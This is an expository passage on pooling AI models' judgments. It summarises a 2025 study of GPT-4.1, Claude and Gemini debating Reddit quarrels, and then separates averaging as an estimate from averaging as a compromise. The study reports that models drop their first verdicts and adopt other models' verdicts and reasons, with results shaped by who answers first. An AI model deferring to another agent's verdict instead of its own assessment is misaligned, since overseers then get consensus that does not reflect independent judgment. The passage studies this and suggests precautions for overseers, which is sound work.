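Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash deliberate over personal quarrels from the Reddit forum described earlier. From a set of 3,272 quarrels, they used the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The possible verdicts were that the narrator was at fault, the other side was, both were, neither was, or the story left out something important. The models had up to four rounds to agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen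 instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach a consensus.

In the first version, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's verdicts and explanations and answered again. They agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the quarrels. When they didn't, one model usually gave way:

| Pair | Quarrels with initial disagreement | Changed its first verdict | Never agreed |
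| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 339 | Claude 282, GPT-4.1 31 | 94 |
| Claude and Gemini | 470 | Claude 341, Gemini 333 | 115 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 464 | GPT-4.1 6, Gemini 412 | 174 |

Gemini therefore changed its verdict in 89% of its disagreements with GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 changed its own in about 1%. Random variation can't explain all the changes in verdict, at least for Claude, whose verdicts hardly varied in the repeated runs described earlier.

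GPT-4.1 also started out much more lenient, clearing the narrator in 79% to 85% of the quarrels, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. A consensus with GPT-4.1 therefore tended to move towards clearing the narrator. The quarrels have no answer key, so the results don't show whether GPT-4.1 had better arguments or was just less likely to change its verdict.

The second version suggests that arguments were only part of the explanation. The models answered in turn, and the second saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 almost never changed a verdict it had already stated, but when Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately in nearly 90% of the quarrels. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%.

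Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated separately how strongly models stick to their own verdicts and how strongly they follow those of other models. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a particular verdict were multiplied by 8.3 if it had given that verdict before, and by 9.2 for each other model that had already given it in the current round. This second factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so the other models' verdicts hardly affected Claude.

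When all three models answered in turn, they agreed on nearly every quarrel, but the verdict could depend on who answered first. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group cleared the narrator in over 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second. Telling models to value consensus as much as correctness made them change their verdicts more often but didn't make them agree more often.

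The researchers ran each deliberation only once, and the models date from early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models. As a simple precaution, an overseer can still record each model's verdict before that model sees any of the others. If the models then deliberate, running the discussion in several orders shows how much the order matters.

Models that agreed on a verdict also partly agreed on the reasons. Another model listed up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models agreed on a verdict, they typically shared about three of the five, significantly more than when they disagreed. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap grew by 30% to 60%. One model may have persuaded the other about what matters, or one may have copied the other's reasons along with its verdict.

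### An estimate or a compromise

Pooling the models' credences about the free buses produces an estimate. The credences all concern the same fact, so it makes sense to reduce noise, give more weight to models with a good record and, if the models have separate evidence, move the result closer to 0 or 1.

Suppose instead that two judges know all the facts of the cottage quarrel. One thinks people must keep their commitments whatever happens, and gives 0.9 to the claim that the dog owner was in the wrong. The other thinks emergencies excuse people, and gives 0.1. The average is 0.5, which looks like doubt, although neither judge has much. If verdicts are correct only relative to a moral standard, the average doesn't estimate anything. If there is a single moral truth, the average could estimate it, but the overseer would need some reason to think the judges' moral errors cancel out.

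The average could still serve as a compromise. The friends might split the disputed half of the deposit, and both might prefer that to a long argument. A compromise is good if the people affected can accept it and it gives each of them a fair say, whether or not it is close to the truth. So a judge's record on factual questions is a poor reason to give that judge more weight, and there is no justification for making the average more extreme. The overseer also has to decide whose values count, and running one model three times shouldn't give it three votes.

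To find out why the judges disagree, an overseer can give them all the same facts and definitions and ask again. If their answers converge, the judges had lacked information or had meant different things. If the answers still differ, the judges may be weighing the same evidence differently or hold different values, and their written reasons can help show which.

On the AGI question, two models might give 0.95 under a loose definition while a third gives 0.1 under a strict one. The average is 0.67, which isn't the right answer under either definition, so the overseer should have every model answer under both definitions and pool the answers for each one separately.

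If the judges' values still differ, the overseer should report the disagreement and what it depends on, particularly when the different verdicts would lead to different actions. A single number would hide the choice from the person who has to make it. Sometimes no choice is necessary. In the cottage quarrel, for example, both judges may agree that the friend should return the money if someone else took the room.
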